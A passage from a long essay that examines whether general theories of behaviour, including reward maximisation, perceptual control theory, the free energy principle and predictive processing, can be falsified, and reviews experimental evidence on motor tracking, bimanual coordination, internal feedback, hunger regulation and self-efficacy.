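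These small models are much easier to learn from than Centaur, and they fit better than most of the models psychologists had written by hand. They are also theories of single tasks, as Simon preferred. Running a separate search on each experiment could produce hundreds of them, which would make Newell's question of how to combine them more pressing than it was in 1972. Researchers could start to answer it by taking a part found in one task, such as a person's 70 per cent reliance on the best expert, and keeping it fixed while predicting the same person's behaviour in another task.

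## Whether a fully general model can turn out to be wrong

The small model would be wrong if the same person put 20 per cent of the weight, instead of 70, on the best expert in the next task. It is harder to say what would make a fully general model wrong. Critics suspect that nothing could, because the theorist can always choose a reward, a prior or a controlled variable that fits whatever happens. For reward maximisation, a short proof shows that the critics are right, at least when nothing limits the choice of reward.

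### A reward for every behaviour

Take any agent whose next action depends only on its history of observations and actions. Write π(h) for the action that it takes after history h. Now define a reward for taking action a after history h:

R(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise

No action can earn more than 1, and this agent earns 1 at every step. Over ten steps it earns 10, while an agent that departs from the pattern even once earns at most 9. Discounting later rewards doesn't change this, because no agent can do better than earning the maximum at every step. The agent therefore maximises its reward, however foolish it is. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever it does. An agent that acts at random also maximises its reward if every action earns 0,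 since all behaviours are then equally good.

So the statement "this agent maximises some reward" rules out no behaviour. The proof also shows why such a reward can't predict anything. Suppose a squirrel has turned left nine times. One such reward gives 1 for a left turn on the tenth occasion, another gives 1 for a right turn, and both fit the first nine turns perfectly.

AI safety researchers have argued over this question because some of them expected any very capable AI to be a maximiser. They reasoned that inconsistent preferences cost money. Suppose a woman prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap. She starts with an apple, swaps it for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple, and has lost three pence to end up with the fruit she started with. But even she maximises some reward if an apple she gets by swapping counts as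 a different prize from the apple she started with, perhaps because she enjoys the swapping itself.

The claim can be wrong again if the reward may depend only on outcomes. If all that matters is what the woman has at the end of the day, and an extra penny is always worth something to her, no reward can make three swaps better than none. Seeing her complete the circle would therefore refute the claim. There is good reason to expect this limit to hold for many agents, because natural selection and training that scores results both tend to remove agents that waste resources. But that reason comes from how the agents came to exist, not from the proof. The limit can also be too strict, because a chess player who wants to win, not merely own the trophy, cares about how she got it.

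The five axioms of Bowling and colleagues likewise specify exactly which preferences a reward of the usual kind can capture, so the cautious taxi and the robot with two buttons count as exceptions. However, the axioms concern preferences between whole histories and gambles over them, and an observer who watches one life sees only a few of those choices.

Another possible limit is to allow only simple rewards. Suppose an agent makes 20 either-or choices, which gives about a million possible sequences. If the theorist can use any reward, every sequence fits some reward. If the theorist can use only rewards that take ten binary digits to write down, there are at most 1,024 rewards, and each makes one sequence the best, ignoring ties. At most one sequence in a thousand can then fit, so a fit would be impressive.

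Simplicity is less help for working out what a particular person wants. If a man on a diet eats a whole cake, he may want to lose weight but have poor self-control, or he may want cake and be acting perfectly rationally. The second explanation is simpler because it doesn't have to describe a weakness, but he would probably reject it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that simplicity alone can't settle what such a person wants, so the theorist also needs some independent idea of how people go wrong.

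*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), a paper about how agents exploit badly chosen rewards, offers a more encouraging result. A reward ranks every possible way of behaving, including partly random ones. If neither of two rewards treats all behaviours as equal, they either give identical rankings or disagree about some pair of behaviours, with one reward favouring the first and the other favouring the second. If an experimenter could offer an agent a choice between any two behaviours, the agent's choices would therefore distinguish between two such rewards whenever their rankings differed. A theorist who names the agent's reward in advance therefore risks being shown wrong, even though merely claiming that the agent has a reward carries no such risk.

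The same trick works for control loops. For any object, define a variable that is 0 while the object does what it does and 1 otherwise. The object always keeps this variable at 0, so even a falling stone "controls" something. To exclude the stone, the theorist has to name a variable that can be measured without first knowing the stone's behaviour, and then disturb it, as in the test for the controlled variable. If the variable is the stone's height, the stone fails the test because it does not counteract the disturbance.

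A marble at the bottom of a bowl also resists disturbance, since it rolls back after a push. To exclude the marble, the theorist must add that the system senses the variable and stops resisting when the sensor is covered. A thermostat meets these conditions because it stops correcting the temperature when someone wraps its sensor in a blanket, but the marble has no sensor. Each added condition makes the claim easier to refute, but the claim then applies to fewer things.

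### Two readings of the free energy principle

In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues partly agree with the critics, describing the principle as so simple that it is "(almost) tautological". Many biological theories try to explain what things must do in order to exist. The free energy principle starts from the fact that something exists, which here means that it keeps to a characteristic range of states behind a boundary, and describes what it must then be doing.

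The example of a buoy shows how close the first step of the derivation comes to a definition. Waves knock the buoy about at random, and an elastic mooring pulls it back. Suppose that when the buoy is x metres from the mooring point, the mooring pulls it back at x/2 metres per second. If the random knocks have a strength of 2, the buoy's position settles into a bell-shaped distribution with a variance of 4. Leaving out a constant, the surprise of finding the buoy at x is then x²/8. The slope of the surprise is x/4, and multiplying it by the strength of the knocks gives x/2, which is the speed assumed for the mooring's pull.

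The buoy therefore moves toward less surprising positions at exactly the speed at which the mooring pulls it. It does act as if it expected to be at the mooring point, but we worked out the surprise from the pull and the knocks, so we can't learn anything new about either from it. The later steps add the boundary and let the inside of a system stand for beliefs about the outside.

*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) reaches the same conclusion about the free energy principle as a whole. The principle assumes that a system maintains a steady state behind a boundary. It then lets us interpret the system's motion as inference, but doesn't predict that motion. The system's "model" is the probability of finding the system in each state. On this descriptive reading, the principle is true of everything that meets its conditions, but gives no information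 about how brains work.

Many people also read the principle as an explanation, on which an organism contains a model of its surroundings and survives by revising it. This claim is informative because it could be false of a particular animal. But it doesn't follow from the animal's existence, and nobody has shown that a thing needs an inner model to persist. A very simple organism in perfectly uniform surroundings, for example, would have nothing to learn and no use for learning machinery, yet the descriptive principle would still apply to it.

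The neuroscientist Alex Gomez-Marin thinks that scientists slip from one reading to the other. In *Making life & mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*, he says that they turn a metaphor into a mathematical model and then mistake the model for what exists. He adds that the principle captures what species share but not how they differ, such as how a shiitake mushroom differs from a beluga whale.

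Friston, in *The Physics of ‘As If’*, replies that "as if" stands for a mathematical equivalence. An astronomer can describe the moon's path exactly by treating the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, although landing there also requires knowing about the craters. Friston argues that one can likewise describe the activity of large groups of neurons exactly as inference.

In *Response to Karl Friston*, the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff answers that a description like the free energy principle is exact only under ideal conditions. He compares the principle to Galileo's law that a ball rolling down one side of a hollow will climb to the same height on the other. No real ball does, because of friction and air, and Kirchhoff means the comparison as a compliment. But we can test Galileo's law on real balls by polishing the track and checking that the ball climbs higher. To test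 the free energy principle in the same way, a defender would need to name a change that brings a brain closer to the ideal and say what we should then observe.

Whether a brain comes close enough to the model's idealized conditions is a factual question. The usual mathematics assumes that the random influences have no memory and that the system settles into a steady state. No animal strictly settles into a steady state, since all animals age and die. Physicists can treat planets as points and lose almost no accuracy, but it isn't clear how much of the free energy result still holds when an animal meets the conditions only roughly.

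Researchers who broadly sympathise with the project have complained that its conditions are hard to define precisely. Sheikhbahaee, Safron and colleagues (2024), in *From Physics to Sentience*, quote an assumption that the laws governing a system stay the same over "some relevant time interval". The paper they were discussing doesn't specify which intervals are relevant. If the laws change within an hour, a defender can always keep the assumption by choosing a shorter interval, such as a minute.

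*The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory*, a 2025 preprint, goes much further. It calls on neuroscientists to retire the principle at once, and accuses it of repackaging ordinary feedback control and of treating every outcome as evidence in its favour. The second charge is correct about anyone who uses the principle as a hypothesis. An observation supports a hypothesis only if the hypothesis made that observation more probable, and a statement that is true whatever happens doesn't make any observation more probable.

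In *If I Exist, I Have Adapted* (Friston and Sobrado, 2026), however, Friston calls the principle "a tool, a rule, a method" rather than a theory. He and his co-authors hold that scientists make a falsifiable claim only when they choose a particular generative model for a particular creature. Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, similarly treats active inference as the falsifiable part, but notes that some researchers think its predictions differ too little from those of other theories. Treating the principle as a method answers the charge that it is a bad theory, but it also means that a successful model of a creature is evidence for that model and not for the principle.

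### Fitting what does not happen

Predictive processing, the family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its own input, doesn't depend on the free energy principle. Two critics nonetheless argued in 2022 that predictive processing is flexible enough to fit any finding. They pointed out that a theory can fail to explain something that happens, or it can allow for things that never happen. They thought the second fault more serious, because a theorist can repair the first by adding an assumption, and each such repair makes the second worse.

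Female crickets, for instance, walk towards a male's song. On the usual account, nerve signals carry information about the sound to the brain, and the cricket probably needs no model of the sound's source. A supporter of predictive processing can relabel the same signals as errors in a prediction of where the male is. Any evidence that the signals vary with the sound supports both accounts equally.

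Their main example is vision. Neuroscientists had long held that the brain has one pathway for what an object is and another for where it is. Supporters of predictive processing explained the split by the structure of the world, since knowing what something is doesn't tell us where it is. In 2021 two researchers argued for a third pathway, which handles moving faces and bodies. The explanation hadn't predicted how many pathways there would be, though it would be easy to add "who" to "what" and "where" and call the new finding a success as well. The new pathway also overlaps with the "what" pathway, since both process faces. Other senses are split differently too. Smell, for example, has one pathway for sensing the surroundings and another for finding a mate.

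Some supporters have defended this flexibility with the complete class theorem from statistics. They take it to show that, for any behaviour, some set of prior preferences makes that behaviour optimal, so one can always describe a patient's odd behaviour in terms of unusual preferences that would make it rational. This is the Bayesian version of giving an agent a reward of 1 for whatever it does. But the theorem, roughly, concerns decision rules that no other rule beats in every circumstance, and it doesn't show that everything people do follows such a rule.

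The critics accept that some forms of predictive processing could turn out to be wrong. The hierarchical version includes predictive coding, which requires separate units in the cortex for predictions and for errors, and neuroscientists could find that there are none. But even this version can fit almost any behaviour, because the wiring it requires places few limits on which predictions the brain makes.

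### The comparison with evolution

One philosopher who defends the free energy principle accepts that people can invent a story to make it fit anything, but points out that they can do the same with evolution. A neuroscientist once published a spoof evolutionary explanation of why gentlemen prefer blondes, and some readers reportedly took it seriously. Nobody concluded that evolution was an empty theory, because a great deal of detailed evidence supports it. The philosopher concedes that the free energy principle has far less evidence, but expects more to accumulate.

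The comparison is a good one, because evolution also has a tautology near its centre. If "fitness" just means the number of surviving offspring, then it is true by definition that the fittest leave the most offspring. But biologists can connect fitness to things that they measure separately. A standard formula in plant and animal breeding is

change in the next generation = heritability × selection difference

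Suppose a field of wheat averages 100 centimetres in height, and a farmer breeds only from plants that average 120. If the heritability of height is 0.4, the next generation should keep 40% of that 20-centimetre difference and average 108. The farmer can estimate heritability beforehand from how much related plants resemble each other, so a harvest that averaged 100 or 120 would show that something was wrong. Evolutionary theory also implies an order in which groups of animals appeared, and fossil rabbits in rocks older than the first fish would seriously undermine it.

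The closest counterpart in theories of the brain is a prior that researchers establish in one experiment and use to explain the results of another. The same defender recommends this as a safeguard against invented stories, and points to independent evidence that people expect light to come from above, objects to move fairly slowly and other people to be looking at them. These priors help explain perception, but they support the general idea that perception combines evidence with expectations, and a scientist can use all three without mentioning free energy.

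He also names findings that would refute the principle. One is that signals travelling down the cortex carry no predictions about how reliable the signals from below will be. Another is that some creature keeps itself within a limited set of states without ever changing its actions or anything inside it. A rock seems to do that, so he suggests restricting the principle to creatures that move around within their range of states.

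This defence is hard to combine with Friston's. If a discovery about the cortex could refute the principle, then the principle is more than mathematics and needs the kind of evidence that evolution has. If it is only mathematics, no discovery about the cortex could count for or against it, and the comparison with evolution is irrelevant.

### The comparison with mechanics

Friston prefers to compare the free energy principle with the principle of least action in physics. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) develops this idea by separating a principle from the mechanical theory derived from it. In this scheme, the free energy principle leads to a mechanics of beliefs, just as least action leads to classical mechanics.

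The action of a path is the total, over time, of an object's kinetic energy minus its potential energy. In simple cases like the one below, the object takes the path with the smallest action. Suppose that someone throws a ball straight up and catches it at the same height two seconds later. Consider paths on which its height after t seconds is ct(2 − t) metres, so that it peaks at c metres. With gravity at 10 metres per second squared, the action for each kilogram of ball is

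(4/3)(c² − 10c)

The action is −32 for a peak of 4 metres, −33.3 for 5 metres, and −32 again for 6 metres. The ball should therefore rise 5 metres, which anyone can check with a tape measure. Friston and his co-authors grant that the principle of least action is not a guide to throwing a ball. But we can use it to calculate a particular throw, and they expect the free energy principle to be usable in the same way for a particular creature once someone has specified its generative model.

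But the two principles leave scientists with very different amounts to specify. We can calculate the ball's energies with standard formulas that also work for pendulums and planets, and the only number we needed to find its path was the strength of gravity. Scientists have no comparable rule for writing down a squirrel's generative model, which includes its preferences and its beliefs about what its actions will do.

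The principle of least action also makes a claim about the world that could have been false. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) points out that not every system of moving parts follows from an action principle. Systems that lose energy to friction, for example, don't fit straightforwardly. If most of nature had been like that, the principle would have had mathematical interest but little use in physics.

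One researcher who has worked on the free energy principle contrasts the principle of least action with an invented rival, the principle of prime action, which states that the action of every path is a prime number. Nobody can refute prime action, because one can always adjust the formula for the action. A 0.3-kilogram ball that rises 5 metres has an action of −10, and adding 13 gives the prime number 3. A path that peaked at 4 metres would have an action of −9.6, and adding 12.6 would also give 3. Prime action therefore fits both the ball's actual path and one it doesn't take, and it needs a new adjustment for each throw. He suggests judging principles by how short a description of the world they allow, and least action does much better on that measure.

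This is a better test than asking whether someone could refute the principle, and either answer is possible. The free energy principle would look like least action if short generative models predicted the behaviour of many animals, and like prime action if every animal and every task needed its own long list of preferences.

Noether's theorem in physics may be a closer analogy, and it shows that a principle can be true by definition and still be useful. Friston and colleagues credit Beren Millidge with suggesting the analogy in a footnote. The theorem connects symmetries with conserved quantities. For example, if the laws governing a system don't change over time, its energy stays constant. The theorem is pure mathematics, so no experiment could refute it, but physicists rely on it because the connection is far from obvious and lets them work out things they didn't know.

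The free energy principle would add understanding in the same way if it led to conclusions about brains that people couldn't easily reach without it. Byrnes has written that he has yet to see one. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* offers an experiment as an example. Its designers drew on active inference and connected a dish of cultured neurons to the video game *Pong*.

Other defenders say that the purpose is to provide a good definition. They want to state in the language of physics what it means for a piece of matter to have beliefs, and they argue that without such a statement we can't be sure the idea makes sense. Mathematicians once assumed that every property defines a set. Then Bertrand Russell asked about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself exactly when it isn't. People noticed the contradiction only because they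 were trying to make their definitions exact. Seeking an exact definition is a respectable aim, but a definition of an agent should at least include people and exclude rocks and flames, and a principle that covers everything that persists needs further conditions to do that.

### How much a good fit is worth

A theory can exclude some results and still be so flexible that its successes mean little. The psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued in 2000 that a good fit to the data is weak evidence by itself. Readers also need to know which plausible results the theory would have ruled out, and whether the measurements were precise enough to show that those results did not occur.

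Suppose an experiment has 100 possible results. A strict theory allows 5 of them, a flexible theory allows 80, and each treats the results it allows as equally likely. If the actual result is one that both allow, both theories fit it, but its probability was 1 in 5 under the strict theory and 1 in 80 under the flexible one. The result therefore favours the strict theory by a factor of 16. The flexible theory can overcome this only by fitting results that the strict one excludes.

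Jeffrey Bowers, who later criticised Centaur, and Colin Davis raised a similar objection to Bayesian theories of the mind in 2012. They called many of these theories "just-so stories", after Kipling's tales of how animals got their features. A Bayesian modeller makes assumptions about what people believe before they see the evidence, how they think the evidence arises, and what they stand to gain or lose. A modeller who chooses these assumptions after seeing the results can make many different results look rational.

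In the earlier example of the tilted line, a visual signal of 10 degrees and a less reliable expectation of 20 gave an estimate of 12. If a person reports 12 degrees, one modeller can say that the person expected 20, and another can say that the person expected 14 with the same variance as the signal, which also gives 12. Because both explanations fit perfectly, neither modeller has learned much about the person.

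The two accounts lead to different predictions if an experimenter blurs the line enough to make the variance of the visual signal four times as large. The modeller who chose 20 degrees must predict a report of 15, and the modeller who chose 14 must predict 13.2. A report of 11 would count against both accounts, provided neither modeller may then choose a new prior.

Thomas Griffiths and his colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis that the Bayesian approach is a framework, and that experiments test the specific models people build with it. They would judge a framework by whether it suggests new predictions and lines of research or yields models that constantly need patching. This standard is fair but slow to apply, because supporters can describe each patch as progress. It would work faster if modellers published their priors before the experiment and reported how often they had to change them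 afterwards.

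## Whether the general models have predicted facts about brains and behaviour

Griffiths and his colleagues would judge a framework partly by whether it suggests new predictions. Perceptual control theory has a long record of numerical predictions, nearly all about people using a joystick or mouse to keep a cursor on a target. *The Assessment and Modeling of Perceptual Control* (Mansell and Huddy, 2018) lists 21 experiments that compared a person's cursor with one steered by a control loop, usually on runs that were new to the loop. In all of them, the paths of the two cursors had correlations of about 0.94 or more. By comparison, when a large group of psychologists repeated published experiments in 2015, they replicated only 36 per cent of the results.

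### Tracking a target

The correlations are less impressive than they look, because the people were good at the task. Suppose a target's typical distance from its average position is 20 per cent of its range, and a person's cursor typically misses the target by 3 per cent of that range. A model that always puts the cursor on the target would then correlate at about 0.99 with the person's cursor.

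A harder test is whether a loop can capture how one person differs from another. Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity*, had 20 adults follow a target that moved up and down unpredictably. Each did two blocks of 15 one-minute runs, then a third block at least a week later. The model updated its joystick position 60 times a second by the rule

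change in output = (K × error − D × output) × time step

The model uses the error from a moment earlier, to allow for the delay between eye and hand. Parker and colleagues adjusted four numbers for each person: the gain K, the damping D, the length of the delay, and the reference value, which is the gap the person was trying to keep between cursor and target.

All four numbers differed between people and stayed fairly constant within each person, with consistency scores between 0.88 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect. A week later, when each model simulated the person it was fitted to, its cursor was off by 1.82 per cent of the target's range, compared with 1.91 per cent for models fitted to other people. In the block done on the first day, the errors were 2.05 and 2.11 per cent. The differences were statistically reliable, but using a person's own model instead of someone else's reduced the error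 by only 3 to 5 per cent.

Parker and colleagues had also set the difficulty so that everyone's cursor stayed within about 3 per cent of the target. A model that put its cursor exactly on the target would have missed people's actual cursor positions by roughly 3 per cent or less. The fitted loop probably did better than that, but most of its accuracy came from everyone following the target.

The reference value is the most distinctive part of the model. Other theories would set it to zero, since the instructions were to keep the cursor on the target. Parker and colleagues found that each person kept to their own reference value, and that these values helped to explain how accurate the simulations were. Powers would expect this if people set their own goals. But someone who sees the cursor as slightly higher than it is would produce the same steady offset while aiming for zero, and the model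 can't distinguish an intended offset from an error in perception.

The evidence is also narrow. By 2020, researchers had published 13 studies that fitted such models to tracking data, with 53 participants in all. The studies supported the claim that people keep to their own reference values and counteract disturbances, and showed that hierarchies of loops could simulate more complicated tracking. None modelled reorganisation, the theory's account of how people learn.

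A simple control loop also has trouble explaining how people follow regular targets. When 28 people followed an irregular target, their cursors lagged behind it by an average of 221 milliseconds. When the target moved in a smooth, repeating wave, the lag fell to 54 milliseconds. People need at least about 100 milliseconds to move a hand in response to what they see, so they must have been anticipating the wave. A loop that reacts only to the target's position can't anticipate, but one whose perceived position includes an allowance for the target's speed can. With realistic delays, that version fitted people's tracking of the wave better. It didn't fit their tracking of the irregular target better, even though people could see that target's speed too. So the loop needed one extra assumption to explain how people anticipate, and would need another to explain when they do.

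### Acting in bursts

Powers's loop acts continuously. If a continuous loop also responds in proportion to its input, a disturbance made up of certain frequencies produces responses only at those frequencies. Gollee, Gawthrop and colleagues (2017), in *Visuo-manual tracking*, used this property to test whether people behave like such a loop. Twelve people used a joystick to control a dot while a computer disturbed it at 100 frequencies between 0.1 and 10 cycles a second. In one task the joystick set the dot's speed. In the others it set the acceleration of a dot that tended to move away from the centre, and the instructions varied.

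Much of the joystick's movement occurred at frequencies that were not in the disturbance. Engineers usually attribute this to random noise in the senses and muscles. Gollee and colleagues compared that explanation with intermittent control, in which the person makes a short plan, carries it out without using new visual information, and looks again only when the dot has strayed far enough from its expected position. Earlier experiments had found that people tracking a target ignore new information for roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds at a time.

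| Task | Continuous loop | Loop with fitted noise | Intermittent control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick sets speed, keep dot central | 48% | 97% | 77% |
| Joystick sets acceleration, keep dot central | 36% | 99% | 85% |
| Same, keep dot still anywhere | 35% | 98% | 88% |
| Same, wait as long as possible before acting | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The figures give the share of the joystick signal's power that each model reproduced. The loop with noise fitted best, but a close fit was almost guaranteed because Gollee and colleagues calculated 100 separate noise values from the data it had to match. Intermittent control added only three numbers, two for how far the dot may stray from the plan and one for a delay. Noise from the eyes and muscles should stay much the same whatever a person is trying to do, but the noise needed to fit the data changed shape when the instructions changed, which also counts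 against the noise explanation. The intervals in the intermittent model changed in a sensible way, and grew to about two seconds when people had to wait as long as possible.

The results count against continuous control of the dot, but not against control in general, because these people were still using feedback. Gollee and colleagues had to give their controller a model of how the dot moves, so that it could plan ahead, and a rule for when to look. A continuous loop may have done so well in Parker's experiment because the joystick set the cursor's position directly. When a joystick sets speed or acceleration instead, quick hand movements largely average out before they reach the screen, and many different hand movements can keep the dot in the same place.

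### Moving two hands together

When people wag both index fingers in parallel, so that both go left and then both go right, many slip at a certain speed into the mirror-image pattern, in which the fingers move inwards together and outwards together. People hardly ever slip from the mirror-image pattern into the parallel one.

*On Intention and Fluctuations in the Coordination Dynamics of Animate Movement* (Dechaux, Sloan and Kelso, 2026) measured this switch in eight people who moved their fingers in time with a metronome as it sped up from one beat a second to three. When told not to resist, five switched from the parallel pattern to the mirror-image pattern at between 1.5 and 2.25 beats a second, and the other three never switched. When told to hold the parallel pattern, three of the five prevented the switch and two only delayed it. Holding the pattern at high speeds made the timing between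 the fingers much more erratic.

An equation that Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published in 1985 describes the switch without any reference value or comparator. Let φ be the angle by which one finger's cycle leads the other's, so that 0 is the mirror-image pattern and 180 degrees is the parallel one. Then

rate of change of φ = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Near 180 degrees, a small slip of size x changes at the rate (a − 4b)x, so it dies away if b is more than a quarter of a. In the model, b shrinks relative to a as the fingers speed up, and once b falls below a quarter of a, any slip grows. Near 0, the rate is −(a + 4b)x, so small slips always die away and the mirror-image pattern stays stable. Haken, Kelso and Bunz designed the equation to produce the switch, so the switch is weak evidence for it. But the equation also implies that the timing should become more erratic shortly before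 the switch, because slips take longer to die away, and experiments have found this.

In a 2001 experiment, people turned two hidden handles to make two flags circle in step. The handles were geared differently, so the hands had to turn at different speeds, which people managed easily. Marken's *The PCT Model of Bimanual Coordination* (2004) models this task with control loops. One loop keeps the angle between the flags at 0, another controls how fast they circle, and both set target speeds for the hands. Like people, the model keeps the flags in step by moving the hands at different speeds. This supports Powers's view that people control what they perceive and let their movements vary.

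People also found it harder to keep the flags 180 degrees apart than in step. The model matches this only because Marken added noise that increases with the angle between the flags. Even with this noise, the model doesn't switch patterns at high speed, and Marken wrote that it does not yet explain why people prefer the flags in step.

The psychologist Andrew Wilson emphasized this failure in *A Quick Review and Analysis of Perceptual Control Theory* (2016). He wrote that perceptual control theory is mostly right about feedback but has no theory of what information people use, so building a model becomes an "unconstrained model fitting exercise". He thought Marken's model controls the wrong variable and preferred one by Geoffrey Bingham. In Bingham's model, people perceive whether two things are moving in the same direction, which gets harder when their speeds differ. Marken replied in the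 comments that the equations of a control loop constrain the model severely. He asked for a diagram or program showing how Bingham's model would keep the flags in step with unequal hands, but didn't get one. He also doubted that the switch mattered much, because pianists don't regularly lapse into playing both parts in symmetry.

Marken's challenge was fair, but the pianists don't support his case, because they had practised for years and the people in these experiments had not. Other evidence favours an explanation based on perception, though not necessarily his. According to *Reduced learning rates but successful learning of a coordinated rhythmic movement*, the same preference appears when two people each move one limb while watching the other, and when people only judge movements on a screen. A limit in the muscles or in the links between the two hands couldn't explain that. These findings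 support Powers's general claim that perception matters, but finding out which perception matters took decades of separate experiments, and the theory gave little guidance on where to look.

### Signals that run from action back to the senses

The brain has a huge number of connections that run against the direction of the usual control loop, in which signals travel from the eye through the visual areas to the motor areas and the muscles, and the loop closes through the outside world. For example, far more nerve fibres run from the main visual area of the cortex back to the relay station that supplies it than run forward from that station.

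Li, Sarma and colleagues (2023), in *Internal feedback in the cortical perception–action loop enables fast and accurate behavior*, point out that a single loop has no direct role for these connections. They examined a simple task in which a hand follows a moving object. Let x be the gap between them. Without any action, the gap is multiplied by a at each step, and the hand can add a correction, u:

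next x = a × x + u + the object's new movement

If the brain senses the gap instantly, the best correction is −ax, which closes the gap in one step, so internal feedback would add nothing. But suppose the brain senses each gap one step late, and a is 1.5. If the object jumps and opens a gap of 1, the gap is 1.5 by the time the brain senses the jump. A controller that reacts only to the old information has to make smaller corrections, because it has no record of how much of the sensed gap it has already corrected. With the best setting, the gap rises to about 1.7 and then shrinks slowly. If a is 2 or more, no setting closes the gap.

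Now suppose the controller subtracts from the incoming signal whatever its own action has already corrected. It senses the gap of 1, calculates that the gap is now 1.5 and would be 2.25 at the next step, and applies a correction of −2.25, which closes the gap completely. One step later, the old gap of 1.5 arrives from the senses, but the subtraction cancels it, so the controller doesn't correct the same gap twice.

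Li and colleagues prove that, in such models, a controller with delays needs internal feedback to perform as well as possible. They reach a similar result for two brain areas that control different limbs. Moving one arm shifts the rest of the body, so each area needs advance information about what the other will do. This could explain why neuroscientists find signals about whole-body movement in the hand area of the motor cortex, and even in the visual cortex.

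Anatomists knew about the connections long before anyone proposed this explanation, so it did not predict them. Li and colleagues do suggest a laboratory test, in which a person's hand rests on a surface and follows an object along a line or around a plane. A controller without internal feedback could still do this task, but it should perform worse than a controller with internal feedback. Their models are highly simplified, and a brain could get by with fewer backward signals if it duplicated some of its motor machinery in its sensory areas. Control theory still explains more here than the term "feedback loop" does, because the explanation comes from adding delays and limits on communication to the loop and then working out what the best controller would have to contain.

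### Hunger

The strongest case for crediting the control loop with a discovery comes from research on body fat. In 1953 the physiologist Gordon Kennedy proposed that the brain regulates fat much as a thermostat regulates temperature. This would require a signal to the brain that depends on how much fat the body has. In 1994 geneticists identified leptin, a hormone that fat cells release in proportion to the body's fat. Mice and people who can't make leptin eat enormous amounts and become very obese, and they lose weight when they receive it. Kennedy's model correctly implied that such a signal existed, though it didn't identify the signal.

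The rest of the loop has fitted the evidence less well. Speakman and Elmquist (2022), in *Obesity*, observe that decades of research on the brain's feeding circuits have revealed little about where or how a set point for fat might be stored. The response to leptin is also lopsided, because a fall in leptin makes animals eat more and burn less energy, while extra leptin has only a modest effect on animals and people who already have enough. Supporters of a set point call this weak response leptin resistance and treat it as a fault.

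Speakman and Elmquist prefer a model with two limits, in which the body resists losing fat below the lower limit and gaining it above the upper one, but does little in between. They point out that Americans gain an average of 0.3 to 0.5 kilograms over the winter holidays and don't lose it afterwards, which would be odd if the body defended one particular weight. In their model, a weak response to extra leptin is normal.

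Weight can even be stable without regulation. Suppose a man eats 2,400 calories a day whatever he weighs, and burns 30 for each kilogram of his body. His weight will settle at 80 kilograms. If illness lowers it to 75, he will burn only 2,250 calories a day, and the surplus will return him to 80. He looks as if he has a set point, but if he starts to eat 2,550 calories a day, his weight will rise to 85 and stay there. Keijer, Hoevenaars and colleagues (2014), in *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation*, favour a "settling point" of this kind, partly because a set point is hard to reconcile with the worldwide rise in obesity. According to *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans*, researchers have not agreed on which of the three models applies to people.

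Hunger depends heavily on a small group of cells at the base of the brain called AgRP neurons. Animals eat voraciously when experimenters switch these cells on, and starve when experimenters silence them. Byrnes uses them to argue that the textbook loop is too narrow. Hormones from an empty stomach excite the cells, and hormones from a full gut and from fat inhibit them. The cells affect hunger, tolerance of pain and how much heat the body produces. Byrnes agrees that this is feedback, but says it only "kinda" has a set point, a comparator and an error signal, since many inputs push the cells up or down and no single part subtracts the current level from a target.

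On the traditional view, which *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* summarises, AgRP activity builds up slowly as the body runs short of energy, makes the animal eat, and subsides as food restores the hormones to their earlier levels. An error signal should behave this way. But recordings from the cells in live mice showed that the activity falls within seconds of a hungry mouse seeing or smelling food, often before its first bite. If this activity were the error that drives eating from moment to moment, the mouse should lose interest in eating as soon as food arrived. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* proposes that the cells release a long-lasting chemical signal, which keeps the mouse eating after their activity has fallen.

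The cells also anticipate a shortage. In *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance*, Walker, Lowenstein and colleagues (2025) removed mice's food at nightfall, when mice normally begin to eat. AgRP activity rose within an hour, before levels of leptin, insulin or ghrelin, a hormone from the empty stomach, changed significantly. They traced at least part of this response to cells that excite the AgRP neurons. These cells become less active when food appears and more active when it goes away. When the team silenced these cells for a long period, the mice ate persistently less.

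None of this refutes the idea of a hunger governor, because Slime Mold Time Mold let their governors predict errors as well as sense them. But a loop that only senses the body's reserves mistimes the signal in both directions. To fit the evidence, the loop has to include a prediction about food, and most of what Walker and colleagues discovered concerns where that prediction comes from.

### Confidence and effort

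Vancouver predicted that self-efficacy, or confidence that one can do a task, may lower performance. This follows from the arithmetic of the loop. Suppose a student wants to reach 10 on some scale of progress and has reached 6. If she judges her progress correctly, the error is 4. If confidence leads her to think she has reached 8, the error is only 2, and she will put in about half the effort.

In 2002 Vancouver and three colleagues tested whether greater confidence can worsen performance, using a game in which players work out a hidden pattern from feedback on their guesses. They raised the confidence of 43 of 87 students, and those students did worse than the others in the next game. In a second experiment, 104 students reported their confidence between games. Those who became more confident also became too sure that they had used the earlier feedback properly, and they were more likely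 to make guesses that the feedback had already ruled out. The second result matters because it concerns how confidence is supposed to affect performance.

Bandura and Locke replied in 2003 by citing nine meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. All nine found that confidence goes with better performance. These findings and Vancouver's can both be true. Suppose Ann scores 8 when her confidence is 8 and 7 when it is 9, while Ben scores 4 when his confidence is 4 and 3 when it is 5. Ann is more confident than Ben and does better, but each does worse when more confident than usual. Mansell and Huddy describe a simulation by Powers that produced the same kind of reversal. Every simulated person worked harder when rewards fell, but across the group, those who got more reward worked harder.

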